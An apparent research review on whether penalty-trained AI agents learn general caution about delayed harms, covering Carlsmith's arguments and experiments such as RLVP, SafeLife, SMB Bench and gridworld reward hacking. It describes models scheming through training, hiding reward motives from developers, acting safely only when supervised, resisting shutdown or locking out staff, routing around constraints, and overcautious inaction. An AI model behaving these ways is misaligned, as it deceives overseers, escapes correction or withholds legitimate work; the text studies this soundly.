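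Another argument that the learned caution will be narrow is that training removes concern that lowers reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing to the world about the importance of the math problem, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely. Training would penalize it for not working on the problem. Running the backup check to prevent a late loss is a more ordinary example of concern that lowers reward.

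How much this matters depends on how often caution and reward conflict. Carlsmith notes that training leaves some slack, so a disposition that reduces reward only slightly may survive. A model that answers honestly because it cares about honesty may earn just as much reward, and it need not think about the future at all. Much ordinary caution also takes little or no extra time. Choosing a private folder for customer records takes no longer than choosing a public one, so a speed bonus doesn't push the agent toward the public folder. Training would therefore probably wear away slow precautions first, and perhaps leave quick ones intact.

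Finally, penalties might improve the agent's forecasts without making it care about what it forecasts. To avoid losing points for failed label jobs, the agent has to learn which programs read the customer table, and it can then also predict that the quarterly statements will fail. General caution requires such predictions, but they are just as useful to an agent looking for deletions that cause trouble only after grading. An agent that can describe a delayed harm may therefore still not avoid it.

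### How much reward a reward-seeking agent cares about

The same disagreement about scope arises for agents that care only about reward. An agent might care about reward only in the current episode, or also in other episodes, including those of other copies of the model. Suppose another copy must print the shop's statements in a later training task and will lose a point if the addresses are missing. An agent that cares only about the current episode skips the backup check, while one that also cares about the other copy's reward runs it. The second agent has avoided a harm beyond its own episode, but it still does not care about an archive that no grader in any episode will read.

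The argument for the wider scope is largely about what the model counts as itself. People usually write about an AI system as one thing with one name, and developers often train all its copies to have the same character. If the model absorbs this view before it learns to seek reward, it might take "my reward" to mean reward for every copy. Episodes in current training are also mostly isolated, so an agent with the wider concern rarely gets a chance to act on it and lose reward as a result.

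When episodes do interact, training favors agents that seek only their own reward over agents that also seek reward for other episodes or copies. For example, developers might ask a model in a separate episode to report honestly whether it cheated on an earlier task. An agent that wanted to protect cheating as a source of future reward would lie, and would lose reward on the report. Similarly, if several copies worked on one codebase and developers scored each on its own part, a copy that spent time helping another would lower its own score. The two motives differ only in whose reward counts, so training might switch an agent from the wider one to the narrower one fairly easily.

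An agent with the wider motive could also learn to hide it by acting as though it cared only about the current episode, so that training would not change the motive and developers would approve the agent for use. The agent would have to understand its training and plan around it, which weaker models would probably do badly. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives a more basic reason to doubt that an agent would learn the wider motive. Concern for reward outside the episode would compete with earning reward inside it, and the agent would have to extend the concept of reward well beyond anything in its training data.

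The narrower motive looks more likely where episodes interact often, but it is less clear which motive to expect where they don't. Neither motive is general caution, but the wider one could easily be mistaken for it, because it leads an agent to give up reward now for something later.

### Longer episodes and the problem of scheming

Carlsmith thinks that training a model on month-long episodes would make concern for the further future somewhat more likely, even though training would still penalize the model for giving up reward within the month for something later. The model would have more practice reasoning about long-term consequences and would know more about them. A model used to looking a month ahead might also drop any limit on how far ahead it cares more readily than one used to looking five minutes ahead, though Carlsmith says he can't justify this intuition.

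Carlsmith presents this as a reason for worry, though it is good news for someone who wants an agent to think about the quarterly statements. He is concerned with scheming, in which a model plays along with its training as a strategy for gaining power for itself or other AIs later. A model has no motive to scheme in this sense unless it cares about something after the episode. If it does, it might have a motive once it comes to believe that it could achieve more of what it wants by getting through training unchanged. The habits of attention that help an agent foresee a data loss three weeks away would also help it plan that far ahead for its own purposes.

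The same issue arises when a reviewer rewards steps in a short episode that seem likely to keep the shop's records safe next year. The agent could learn to care about the records or to please the reviewer. Carlsmith suggests that if the reviewer judges well and is hard to manipulate, an agent that cares about the real result might get just as much reward, because it spends no effort thinking about the reviewer. But a reviewer who relies on forecasts can't easily distinguish between long-term goals that lead to the same steps today. The length of the episode also doesn't limit how far ahead the agent learns to look in this kind of training.

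The remedies conflict as well. Carlsmith proposes that developers catch unwanted long-term goals before the model understands its training. They could offer a model that collects gold coins a chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and train it not to accept. An agent that runs the backup check makes the same kind of trade when it gives up 0.1 now to prevent a loss in three weeks. Unless developers choose the cases carefully, training that discourages the first trade might also discourage the second.

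### Concern that restrains action

One response is to separate two things that "caring about later consequences" can mean. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* distinguishes ambition, which is how much an AI wants the power that misconduct could bring, from inhibition, which is how averse it is to the misconduct itself. He hopes that safety can rest largely on motives that apply to actions. An agent with a rule against lying refrains from telling a lie now even if this will predictably lead it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world.

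Suppose the shop agent predicts that careless staff will delete the archive once the owner switches the agent off. An agent whose goal is that no addresses are ever lost has a reason to resist being switched off, or to lock the staff out, while an agent that only refuses to lose addresses through its own actions does not. Both agents run the backup check, so the second seems to offer the caution developers want with less of the danger.

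The distinction is harder to apply to delayed harm than to lying. An agent can often tell that a statement is a lie by comparing it with what it believes. Deleting the tables, however, is harmful only because of what will happen in three weeks, so the agent has to predict that outcome and object to it. In a sense, this means the agent cares about outcomes, but it uses the prediction only to reject one of its own options, and this restriction is enough to remove the motive for locking out the staff.

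The separation is less clear for an agent that runs a service for months. If a disk is failing, waiting, copying the data and shutting the service down may each harm somebody. A rule that only rejects harmful actions might reject all three, so the agent would have to compare outcomes to choose. A concern that only restrains the agent would also give it no reason to report a security hole somebody else left, so developers would have to ask for that separately.

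Carlsmith's main worry is what AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If a constraint rules out one route to a goal, an agent that pursues the goal hard enough may find a similar route that the constraint doesn't cover. An agent told to cut storage costs might refuse to delete the archive but move it to a cheap provider that erases unpaid accounts after ninety days. The problem gets worse as more routes become available to the agent, so Carlsmith wants developers to limit agents' capabilities as well as their goals.

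The constraint also needs the right strength. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to the chance of losing the addresses. Suppose that skipping the check is worth 1.1 with a 2% chance of loss, that checking is worth 1.0 with a 0.1% chance, and that refusing the job is worth 0. The agent prefers checking to skipping when

1.0 − 0.001w > 1.1 − 0.02w,

so w must be above about 5.3. It refuses the job altogether once w passes 1,000. An absolute prohibition corresponds to an infinite weight, and an agent with one would turn down every job that carried any risk of loss. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea for AIs for roughly this reason. A finite weight leaves room for error in both directions, although in this example the workable range is wide.

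Carlsmith is more optimistic about small errors in the concept of harm itself. A system with a slightly odd idea of what a cat is can still sort photographs of cats well enough, but it might produce something very strange if someone used it to search for the most catlike image possible. He thinks rejecting bad actions is more like sorting photographs, so an approximate concept may be enough. This is plausible where training has included many examples near the line between harmful and harmless. It is less plausible for delayed harms, because graders never labelled them and nobody knows how closely the agent's concept matches the intended one there.

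*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* is more sceptical of the general approach. It argues that deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions (such as a duty not to harm), offers no easy route to safe AI, and that systems which follow it might pose distinctive risks beyond that of learning it imperfectly. The paper also treats moral correctness and safety as separate aims and puts safety first. An agent could therefore have a respectable moral rule against causing harm and still be unsafe.

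Restraining concern does seem to allow useful caution without a motive to scheme, at least for an agent with a limited task and limited permissions. But a deduction for lost addresses doesn't favour it over a goal of preserving addresses, since both lead the agent to run the check. To separate them, developers would need tasks in which the agent could prevent someone else's mistake by exceeding its authority, but would lose points for doing so. As with other training tasks, an agent that cared only about its score would also learn to pass these.

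### What changes as agents become more capable

Some of these arguments imply that caution will improve with capability. A more capable model should have a richer concept of harm and make better predictions, so it should recognize a leaked password as harmful even if training penalized only lost records. It should also better understand what its developers meant by a penalty. The arguments from cues and unblocked routes imply the opposite, because a more capable agent is better at telling when nobody will check and at finding ways around a rule.

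The simplicity arguments don't clearly favor either kind of caution. If penalties are varied and capacity is limited, a model is pushed toward one broad rule, but a larger model has more room for narrow ones. Similarly, the argument that foresight extends past the episode boundary is strongest for an agent that can't tell where the boundary is. Such an agent may avoid delayed harms partly because it doesn't know they fall outside the episode, and it could stop avoiding them as it learns more about its training.

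More capable agents could therefore score higher on one measure of caution and lower on another. If score-based caution became more common, agents would get better at avoiding new kinds of harm within the episode, but would more often skip the backup check when the loss came after grading. A developer who tested only harms the grader could detect would see steady improvement. Tests of late harms would help, but they become harder to interpret as models grow more capable. Carlsmith points out that a coin-collecting model that understands its training might refuse an offer of more coins later because accepting would reveal its goal.

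## Experiments that penalize harmful actions in trained agents

Before language models could act as agents, researchers tested penalties on small agents that began with no knowledge of the world. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) built worlds of 5 × 5 squares, each with one square of lava and one goal. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping onto the lava. Either event ended the episode, and an agent that did neither within 50 steps scored 0. After training, the agent faced layouts it had never seen. Lava was still the only danger, so the experiment did not test how the agent handled new kinds of harm.

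A standard agent that never entered the lava in its training layouts could still walk into it in new ones, even after training on 1,000 layouts. Two changes made this rarer. One was to train nine networks separately and act on their average estimate of each move. In one example, a single network rated a step onto the lava as the best move, but the average did not. The other was to add a blocker, a separate classifier that learned which moves had ended in lava and vetoed similar ones. The agent then tried its next-best move, and the episode ended if the blocker vetoed them all. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than standard agents. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker vetoed too many safe moves, which would be a simple form of over-caution.

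Averaging did little in a simplified version of CoinRun, the coin-collecting game described earlier. In the small grid, lava kills the agent one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun an agent that jumps badly can't correct itself in mid-air and lands in the lava a few steps later. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this delay makes the falls harder to prevent. The agents' value estimates fit that suspicion, since they predicted a fall much better one step ahead than ten steps ahead. But CoinRun is harder in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

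### A penalty that doesn't name the harm

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a richer test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. The board also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the agent's score. The test compares the green cells at the end of the episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

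Wainwright and Eckersley regard penalizing the agent specifically for damaged green cells as cheating, even though it would be easy. Real side effects are too numerous to list, so they want to know whether an agent can avoid damage that its penalty doesn't single out. They instead penalized the agent for every cell, of any colour, that differed from its starting state. The agents still did a lot of damage at moderate penalties and tended to do nothing at higher ones. On boards with spawners, which create new cells at random, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners because this kept the board closer to its starting state.

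One set of levels tested foresight directly. To reach the exit, the agent had to get past a yellow pattern that would regrow if disturbed and a green one that would not. Crossing either pattern looks much the same until the yellow one regrows. Agents found these levels hard even without a penalty. With a mild penalty, they almost never reached the exit and did no less lasting damage.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a subtler penalty in the same game. It charges the agent for changing what it could achieve later:

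penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|.

R is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Q estimates how well the agent could later pursue a goal unrelated to its task. If λ is 0.1 and destroying a pattern would lower Q from 10 to 4, the agent loses 0.6 points for destroying it. The full method can average over several such goals. The main experiments used one, produced by a network that compressed scenes from random play into a single number, and the agent was not told that green cells mattered.

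| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

These agents faced the same boards in the test as in training. In separate runs on the first task, some agents got a new board in every episode, and the penalized ones still did less damage than the unpenalized ones. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

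Nobody had listed damage to green patterns as a harm, but the agent lost points in training whenever such damage changed Q. It could therefore learn to avoid that damage directly from the penalty, without generalizing from other harms. The penalty also accounts for delayed effects only to the extent that Q does. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Turner and colleagues used, an effect 100 steps away has about 5% of the weight of an immediate one.

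### Charging a language model for each bad command

*RLVP*, a July 2026 preprint by one researcher at the company Pine AI and another at the University of Washington, takes the opposite approach and lists the forbidden acts. Its training has two channels. The first is the usual reward for the outcome. In the second, a program checks every action against fixed rules. It deducts λ from only the tokens of an action that breaks a rule, and credits β to the tokens of an action that meets an outstanding requirement. The training software normalizes the two channels separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

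In the shop migration, one rule might require a backup check before any deletion. The deduction would apply to the delete command if the agent had skipped the check, and the credit would apply to the check itself. The agent can then learn even from a group of attempts that all fail the final tests. Without the deduction and credit, every group-relative advantage in that group would be zero.

The agent is penalized immediately, as it would be by a reviewer who noticed the skipped check, so a rule can guard against a loss three weeks away if somebody foresaw that loss. But the penalty is for the act, whatever its consequences, so the agent can learn to obey the rule without learning anything about quarterly statements.

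The preprint first tests the method on made-up system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. When trained on the outcome alone, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters learned the tasks but broke rules in almost every episode. With the full method, they broke no rules in nearly all episodes, and success stayed high. The test used new instances of the same tasks, with the same rules.

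The more realistic test uses TerminalBench, a collection of tasks in which the agent types real shell commands into a sealed-off container. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. *RLVP* reports these averages over five runs of a 4-billion-parameter model:

| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
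| Share of tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell almost sixfold while the agent remained active, going from roughly one violation per productive action to one per twenty. The difference in success rate between the two agents was smaller than the variation between runs. However, both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment provides little evidence of how restraint would affect the success rate of an agent that could usually finish its tasks. The preprint lists this as a limitation.

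How the work was done also affects how much confidence its results deserve. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, coding, experiments and writing, while the researchers directed and reviewed it by voice. Some details are unresolved. For example, the chart for the made-up tasks lists three runs in its title and five in its caption. The drop in violations is large enough to take seriously, but it would be good for another group to repeat the work.

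### The inaction trap

An agent that can only lose points does best by doing nothing. *RLVP* calls this the inaction trap. Its clearest demonstration comes from theorem proving, where the penalized act was only an invalid proof step. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on this penalty alone ended with essentially no successes in all three runs. Adding a reward for valid steps prevented this failure in one of the three runs, while several signals that contained no penalty prevented it in every run.

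Even an outcome reward may not be enough if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a clumsy attempt succeeds a tenth of the time, earning 1 point when it does, and loses an average of 0.3 points in penalties. Its expected score is −0.2, compared with 0 for doing nothing and 0.1 for an attempt that succeeds equally often without violations. The violation-free attempt is best, but an agent that has seldom managed one will first learn that doing nothing is better than trying. The full method therefore pairs each penalty with a credit and begins with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

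Poorly chosen rules caused a similar collapse in an airline customer-service benchmark. Generic rules such as "confirm before calling" had little to do with what made a task succeed, and the easiest way for the agent to follow them was to avoid the risky calls. Rules drawn from the airline's procedures prevented the collapse, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained with outcome reward alone.

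Penalties and credits also can't teach a precaution that the agent never tries. In one test, an agent had to read an access list and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write silently failed. The agent never read the list, even with the rule in its instructions, so every method that relied only on reward failed. A single demonstration fixed this. Reward alone would also fail to teach an agent to test backups if it never tried testing one.

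*RLVP* tested replacing written rules, which cover only what somebody thought to include, with a critic model that judges each action. The critic was a copy of the trained model. In a customer-service task, it caught every violation that the rules caught, and only about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Yet agents trained on its judgments never completed the task and averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the rules. The preprint attributes these results to the critic's false positives.

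The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Across three runs, agents trained on the rules had an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which would result if one run always succeeded and the other two never did. The experiments also didn't test a stronger model as the judge, though a developer would probably use one.

### The rules that nobody left out

*RLVP*, including its appendices, reports no test of whether agents follow rules they weren't penalized for breaking in training. The preprint also doesn't describe a separate set of test tasks for the shell tasks. The study therefore cannot show whether an agent that has stopped dropping databases would also hesitate to email a shop's customers, or even avoid a destructive command missing from the list of penalized commands.

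The missing comparison would take fairly little work. The rule program already detects each kind of violation, so an experimenter could switch off the deduction and credit for one rule during training and count how often the agent breaks that rule afterwards. If violations of the unpenalized rule fell as well, the narrowest form of specific avoidance would become less plausible.

A related experiment in one appendix replaces the hand-written rules for a set of file tasks with three general ones, based on whether a tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. Learning was almost as efficient with the general rules. Like the penalty in SafeLife, these rules broaden what is penalized, so the result doesn't show how far the effects of a narrow penalty generalize.

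### A penalty that applies only under supervision

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) varied whether the agent is penalized for a bad act, which *RLVP* held fixed. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small test worlds, into text that a language model can read. Several of these worlds have both an observed reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden reward, which also counts safety violations that the observed reward misses.

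In the Absent Supervisor world, a punishment square lies on the short route to the goal. Stepping on it always lowers the hidden reward, but lowers the observed reward only in episodes with a supervisor. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same worlds, the safe detour takes nine steps and scores 41 on both measures.

Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with a group-relative method. Before training, all of them scored around −50 or worse. After training, two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden one. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had not finished training, reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. Both scores rose because the agents had learned to find the goal, but training opened a gap of about 15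 points between the observed and hidden rewards.

The usual remedies did not close this gap. Çağatan and Zhao tried the following on smaller models:

- a method that gives credit to individual steps, in place of one score for the whole attempt;
- instructions to explore and to question the obvious move, which delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it;
- a longer record of the agent's own recent moves;
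- a bonus for randomness, which changed nothing at a low setting and made the output incoherent at a high one.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, saying that the models head for the goal so readily that they never try the detour. That may explain why the models cross the square under supervision, but it can't be the whole explanation. Without a supervisor, crossing the square earns more observed reward than the detour, so an agent that explored thoroughly would learn to take the detour only when supervised.

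That policy would be a very pure form of score-based caution. The reported averages for trained agents combine episodes with and without a supervisor, so it isn't clear how close any agent came to that policy. An agent that always crosses the square and one that crosses only when unwatched would both show a gap between the scores. Separate averages for the two kinds of episode would distinguish the two agents.

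Training worked much better where the two scores coincide. In a world called Distributional Shift, the agent must avoid lava whose position changes between training and testing, much as in the grids of Kenton and colleagues. Models of every size improved from about −50 or worse, and their test scores stayed close to their training scores. This sort of training seems able to teach agents to avoid a familiar danger in a new place, at least in a small world.

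A different penalty, a point lost for each step, backfired in a world with an island surrounded by water, where walking into the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water quickly, since this lost fewer points than wandering in search of the goal. One run of the largest model found the goal reliably, but others did not.

Some results from larger models without this training show that a safe score can be misleading. In one world, a square may shut the agent down, and the hidden reward measures whether the agent interferes with the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

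### When the surrounding program changes

A skill that transfers to new instances of a task may still depend on the scaffold, the program that presents the task to the model. *Playing with Fire* tests this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, using three scaffolds that differ in how much of the reasoning they leave to the model. A 4-billion-parameter model improved a lot on the scaffolds used in training but failed on a new one that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training on one scaffold could also make it worse on another it had already practised. A 120-billion-parameter model, which knew Hanabi better to begin with, carried its gains over to every new scaffold.

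An agent that has learned not to type a deletion command into a shell might still delete the same files through a Python script or a button on a web page. The Hanabi result suggests that larger models may transfer more of what they learn than small models do, and the main *RLVP* results come from a model of the smaller size. However, the Hanabi result is only indirect evidence about penalties, because it measures skill at a card game rather than avoidance of harm.

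*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, in which models learned unwanted tricks such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. Some of these tricks carried over to other tasks, though in limited ways.

### What new instances can show

An agent that follows the rules it was penalized for breaking, even in tasks it has not seen, has done more than memorize episodes. That is useful to a developer who can list the acts that matter most. But specific avoidance, score-based caution and general caution could each explain the drop in violations from 3.71 to 0.66.

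## Experiments that train agents on delayed consequences

In most of the experiments on penalized actions, the penalty came soon after the act. When damage takes weeks to appear, the agent also has to work out which of its many decisions caused it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated business that poses this problem and trained a model on it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to directly testing how lessons about delayed harm generalize, although every delayed harm it measured counted toward the agent's score.

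### A wholesaler that loses customers slowly

The simulation, SMB Bench, covers 90 days at a fresh produce wholesaler. Each morning the model starts a new conversation, and only the company's records and its own notes carry over from earlier days. The model then compares suppliers' offers, places orders and ends the day. Six restaurants and caterers order in advance, and walk-in shoppers buy what is on the shelves.

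Under-ordering can lose sales in ways that are easy to miss. Sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought if the shelf hadn't been empty, so a model that orders to match past sales may keep ordering too little. In some quarters, if deliveries to restaurants and caterers fall 10% short for three weeks, the business also loses two-thirds of those customers' orders. The model can prevent this by turning on protection for a customer, which makes the simulator buy any missing produce at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price. The business pays for protection immediately, but the benefit comes weeks later.

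Bansal and colleagues ran six businesses under three conditions. Missed deliveries reduce later orders in customer-loss quarters but not in normal ones. In supplier-shock quarters, missed deliveries also reduce later orders, and from Day 21 the cheapest supplier delivers late and cancels more often. Everything the model can see on the first day is the same in all three conditions, so it has to infer from later events which kind of quarter it is in.

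The grader calculates profit once, after the last day. Across 859 scored quarters, only 3 of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16) | −$8,667 |

The scripted expert used only information the models could also see, and it protected every customer from the first day. But profit depends on many buying skills, so a poor result doesn't by itself show poor foresight. The models' notes are more informative about their foresight than their profits are.

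### Seeing the damage without stopping it

Bansal and colleagues examined the notes and reasoning of nine models in 323 quarters in which customers reacted to missed deliveries. In 69 of those quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In only 12 (3.7%), the model both wrote this and extended protection to all six customers within three mornings.

These percentages somewhat understate the models' performance, because Gemini 4 Argon had protected every customer by Day 14 in all its customer-loss quarters and had little left to diagnose. Models acted promptly in 12 of the 69 quarters in which they had identified the cause (about 17%), which is a better measure of the gap. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters and never acted in time, while orders from its unprotected customers fell by more than 80%.

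The models were also slow to restock. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 notes calling for more stock after long shortages, but followed only 8 of them with larger orders. When the researchers replayed those episodes in the simulator with the orders placed, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of its quarterly sales.

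This doesn't show that the models were indifferent to the losses, because a model that starts each morning afresh may lose track of a plan or focus too much on today's costs. An agent's motives may lead it to describe a delayed harm without avoiding it, as argued earlier, but poor planning could produce the same behaviour.

Some of the caution in these runs was also largely unrelated to consequences. Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased protection by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters, but by 26 points in normal quarters, where protection brought no later benefit. None of the nine models clearly increased protection more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones. Without the normal quarters for comparison, Fable's increase might have looked like learning from its mistakes.

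Giving an agent a forecast doesn't reliably make it safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a second model call predict what a proposed action would lead to. In office-style computer tasks, agents that consulted this forecast usually changed their action, but the change improved safety in at most 20% of the cases counted. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, possibly because any warning makes an agent more hesitant, whatever the warning says.

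When the software blocked actions until the forecast looked safe, all four agents followed the safety rules more often in the office tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra's adherence score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100. But blocking used about six times as many tokens, and the results in simulated household tasks were mixed. These forecasts were made while the agents were working, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would learn from training on them.

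### Training from replayed mornings

Bansal and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on four of the six businesses. They used the fifth to choose instructions and methods, and kept the sixth for a final test.

Two simpler methods had failed. The first rewarded good restocking decisions one at a time. The model's score on those decisions rose while quarterly profit fell, because products share trucks, storage space and cash. The second trained an earlier Qwen model to copy 65,235 actions from 44 profitable runs by frontier models. This model broke down before the end of the quarter in 17 of 24 tests that started on Day 60, and it never beat the run it started from.

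The method they settled on relies on the simulator's ability to recreate any morning exactly. The software took a morning between Day 60 and Day 85 from another model's run and had Qwen finish the quarter four times. All four attempts had the same history and the same later chance events, so the differences in profit came from Qwen's choices. An attempt earned a reward R of 1 if it finished properly and made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Its weight in the update was

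A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (mean of R + ε).

If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25, so the success gets a weight of about +3 and each failure gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation, as described earlier, would give +1.73 and −0.58, so this method puts more weight on rare successes.

In one example from a Day-60 morning, two attempts beat the original run by $907 and $748. A third switched off protection, left customers about 110 kg short and missed the target by $94. The fourth ran out of cash and missed by $105. The first two attempts got +1 and the other two got −1. The harm to customers affected the update only through total profit.

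Training consisted of 64 attempts, split across four updates. In half of the 16 groups, all four attempts succeeded or all four failed, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

Using profit in dollars as the reward worked badly, although it seems to preserve more information. A run that broke down counted as a loss of $65,000, which made every surviving attempt in its group look good, including some that trailed the original run by more than $3,000. Over the same four updates, the share of attempts that finished fell to 69%, compared with 94% under the all-or-nothing reward. The two training recipes also differed in other ways, but the very large penalty seems to have swamped the smaller differences that the model needed to learn from.

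### Results at an unseen business

The researchers ran the trained and untrained versions through 12 quarters each at the sixth business, with identical instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model reversed protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognition of stockout effects in its reasoning | 84.7% | 85.6% |
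| Produce missing from customers' deliveries, per quarter | 75 kg | 58 kg |
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training hardly changed how often the model recognized the effects of empty shelves, but the trained model kept protection on much more consistently. In its worst quarter, the untrained model misread one onion order and calculated that protection cost about eleven times the penalty it avoided. It then switched protection off 31 times over two days. Customers received 441 kg less than they had ordered, and the grader charged the business $4,177 for their lost future orders. The trained model never switched protection off in any normal or customer-loss quarter.

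The improvement in profit is uncertain. The difference was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so two standard errors either way gives a range from a decrease of about $800 to an increase of about $3,800. The trained model also had a higher average at the fifth business, but only because one untrained run broke down and received a fixed score of −$25,000. The researchers' selection rule had picked the untrained model.

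The test also had limited ability to show that caution had generalized. Both versions received instructions saying that leading buyers protected every customer from the first morning and seldom switched protection off, a rule the researchers had written after studying the four training businesses. In the four customer-loss quarters of the test, the untrained model left no customer short, so training had no shortfalls to prevent. All the losses above $10,000 came in supplier-shock quarters. Each version faced only four of those, and the fall from 25% to 8% reflects a drop from three bad quarters to one.

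The test placed the model in a new business, but missed deliveries and unreliable suppliers had been part of training, and their effects on profit counted as they had before. An agent could do well whether it had only learned to leave protection on, predicted its score, or cared about the customers. The experiment gives some evidence that training can make an agent follow a known precaution more consistently in a new setting, but very little evidence about harms the agent has never been penalized for.

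Consistent protection was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of this spending occurred when it could have bought from ordinary wholesalers on credit. In 5 of the 12 quarters, it ran so short of cash that some protection failed.

At the fifth business, researchers replaced a rule that allowed exceptions with one that protected everyone, and added a limit on stock. The untrained model's result improved by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and worsened by $9,346 in normal ones. The quarters look alike at first, so a careful buyer has to pay for some protection that turns out to be unnecessary. But an agent that keeps paying after the evidence shows no danger is over-cautious.

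### Charging for losses after the last day

Customers who leave near the end of the quarter would barely affect its profit, so an agent could gain by dropping protection in the final week. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues subtract a closing reserve. If earlier shortfalls have reduced a customer's orders, the grader deducts 30% of the price of the demand lost over 28 further days.

Suppose a restaurant used to buy $200 of produce a day and has cut this to $100 by the last day. The charge is 28 × $100 × 0.30 = $840. If emergency purchases costing an extra $500 would have kept the restaurant's orders at $200, skipping them would raise profit by $500 without the reserve. With the reserve, it lowers profit by $340. (These figures are invented and ignore sales lost before the quarter ends.)

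The closing charge affected training. Of four attempts that started from the same Day-66 morning, only one beat the original run. That attempt had turned on protection for everyone on Day 82, which made its closing charge $226 to $398 lower than those of the other three. It received the full weight of +3.

The reserve resembles Pardo and colleagues' bootstrapping, except that the designers wrote a formula instead of having the agent learn an estimate from experience. A formula can penalize a loss that would occur only after every training run has ended, but only if someone anticipated the loss and the grader can measure its early signs. The simulator tracks each customer's loss of confidence in the business, whereas a real wholesaler would see only smaller orders, which could have many causes.

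The reserve is also approximate. It charges the same amount for a customer who returns after 28 days as for one who never returns. It covers customers whose orders have already fallen, but not those who would find nothing to buy on Day 90. The trained model protected customers, which the closing charge rewarded, but its plan for the last day noted that later arrivals would be "worthless at close", and it decided to buy no stock. This made sense under the valuation rules it had been given, but a real business would open the next morning short of stock.

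The reserve also cannot teach the model about harms that the simulator leaves out. If old salad made a diner ill, or steep emergency buying emptied the local market for other shops, the agent would lose no points. All the harms in SMB Bench matter because they reduce the wholesaler's own profit. Bansal and colleagues also screened out candidate problems that did too little financial damage, which is reasonable for a business benchmark but leaves no test of concern for anyone else. A more direct test would be to train an agent with a closing charge for one kind of harm and see whether it also avoided another kind that carried no charge.

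### Feedback after a simulated outcome

When a chatbot is trained on human feedback, people usually rate its answers before finding out whether the advice worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that this rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic. A shopper who needs an 8K television will be pleased to hear that one is available, even if the claim is false and disappoints them later. To fix this, the researchers simulate the purchase and its result before asking for the rating.

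In the main experiment, a chatbot answered questions about three products, and a larger language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. The researchers measured the shopper's true utility as follows:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing;
- −1 if the product did not meet the stated need;
- the cheapest suitable product's price divided by the price paid, if it did.

A shopper who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 gets a true utility of 0.8. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate ratings received very high ratings, but its average true utility was −0.71. When the rater learned whether the product met the shopper's need before rating, the trained chatbot reached +0.18, with lower ratings. Simulating the outcomes with the small chatbot itself worked almost as well, at +0.12.

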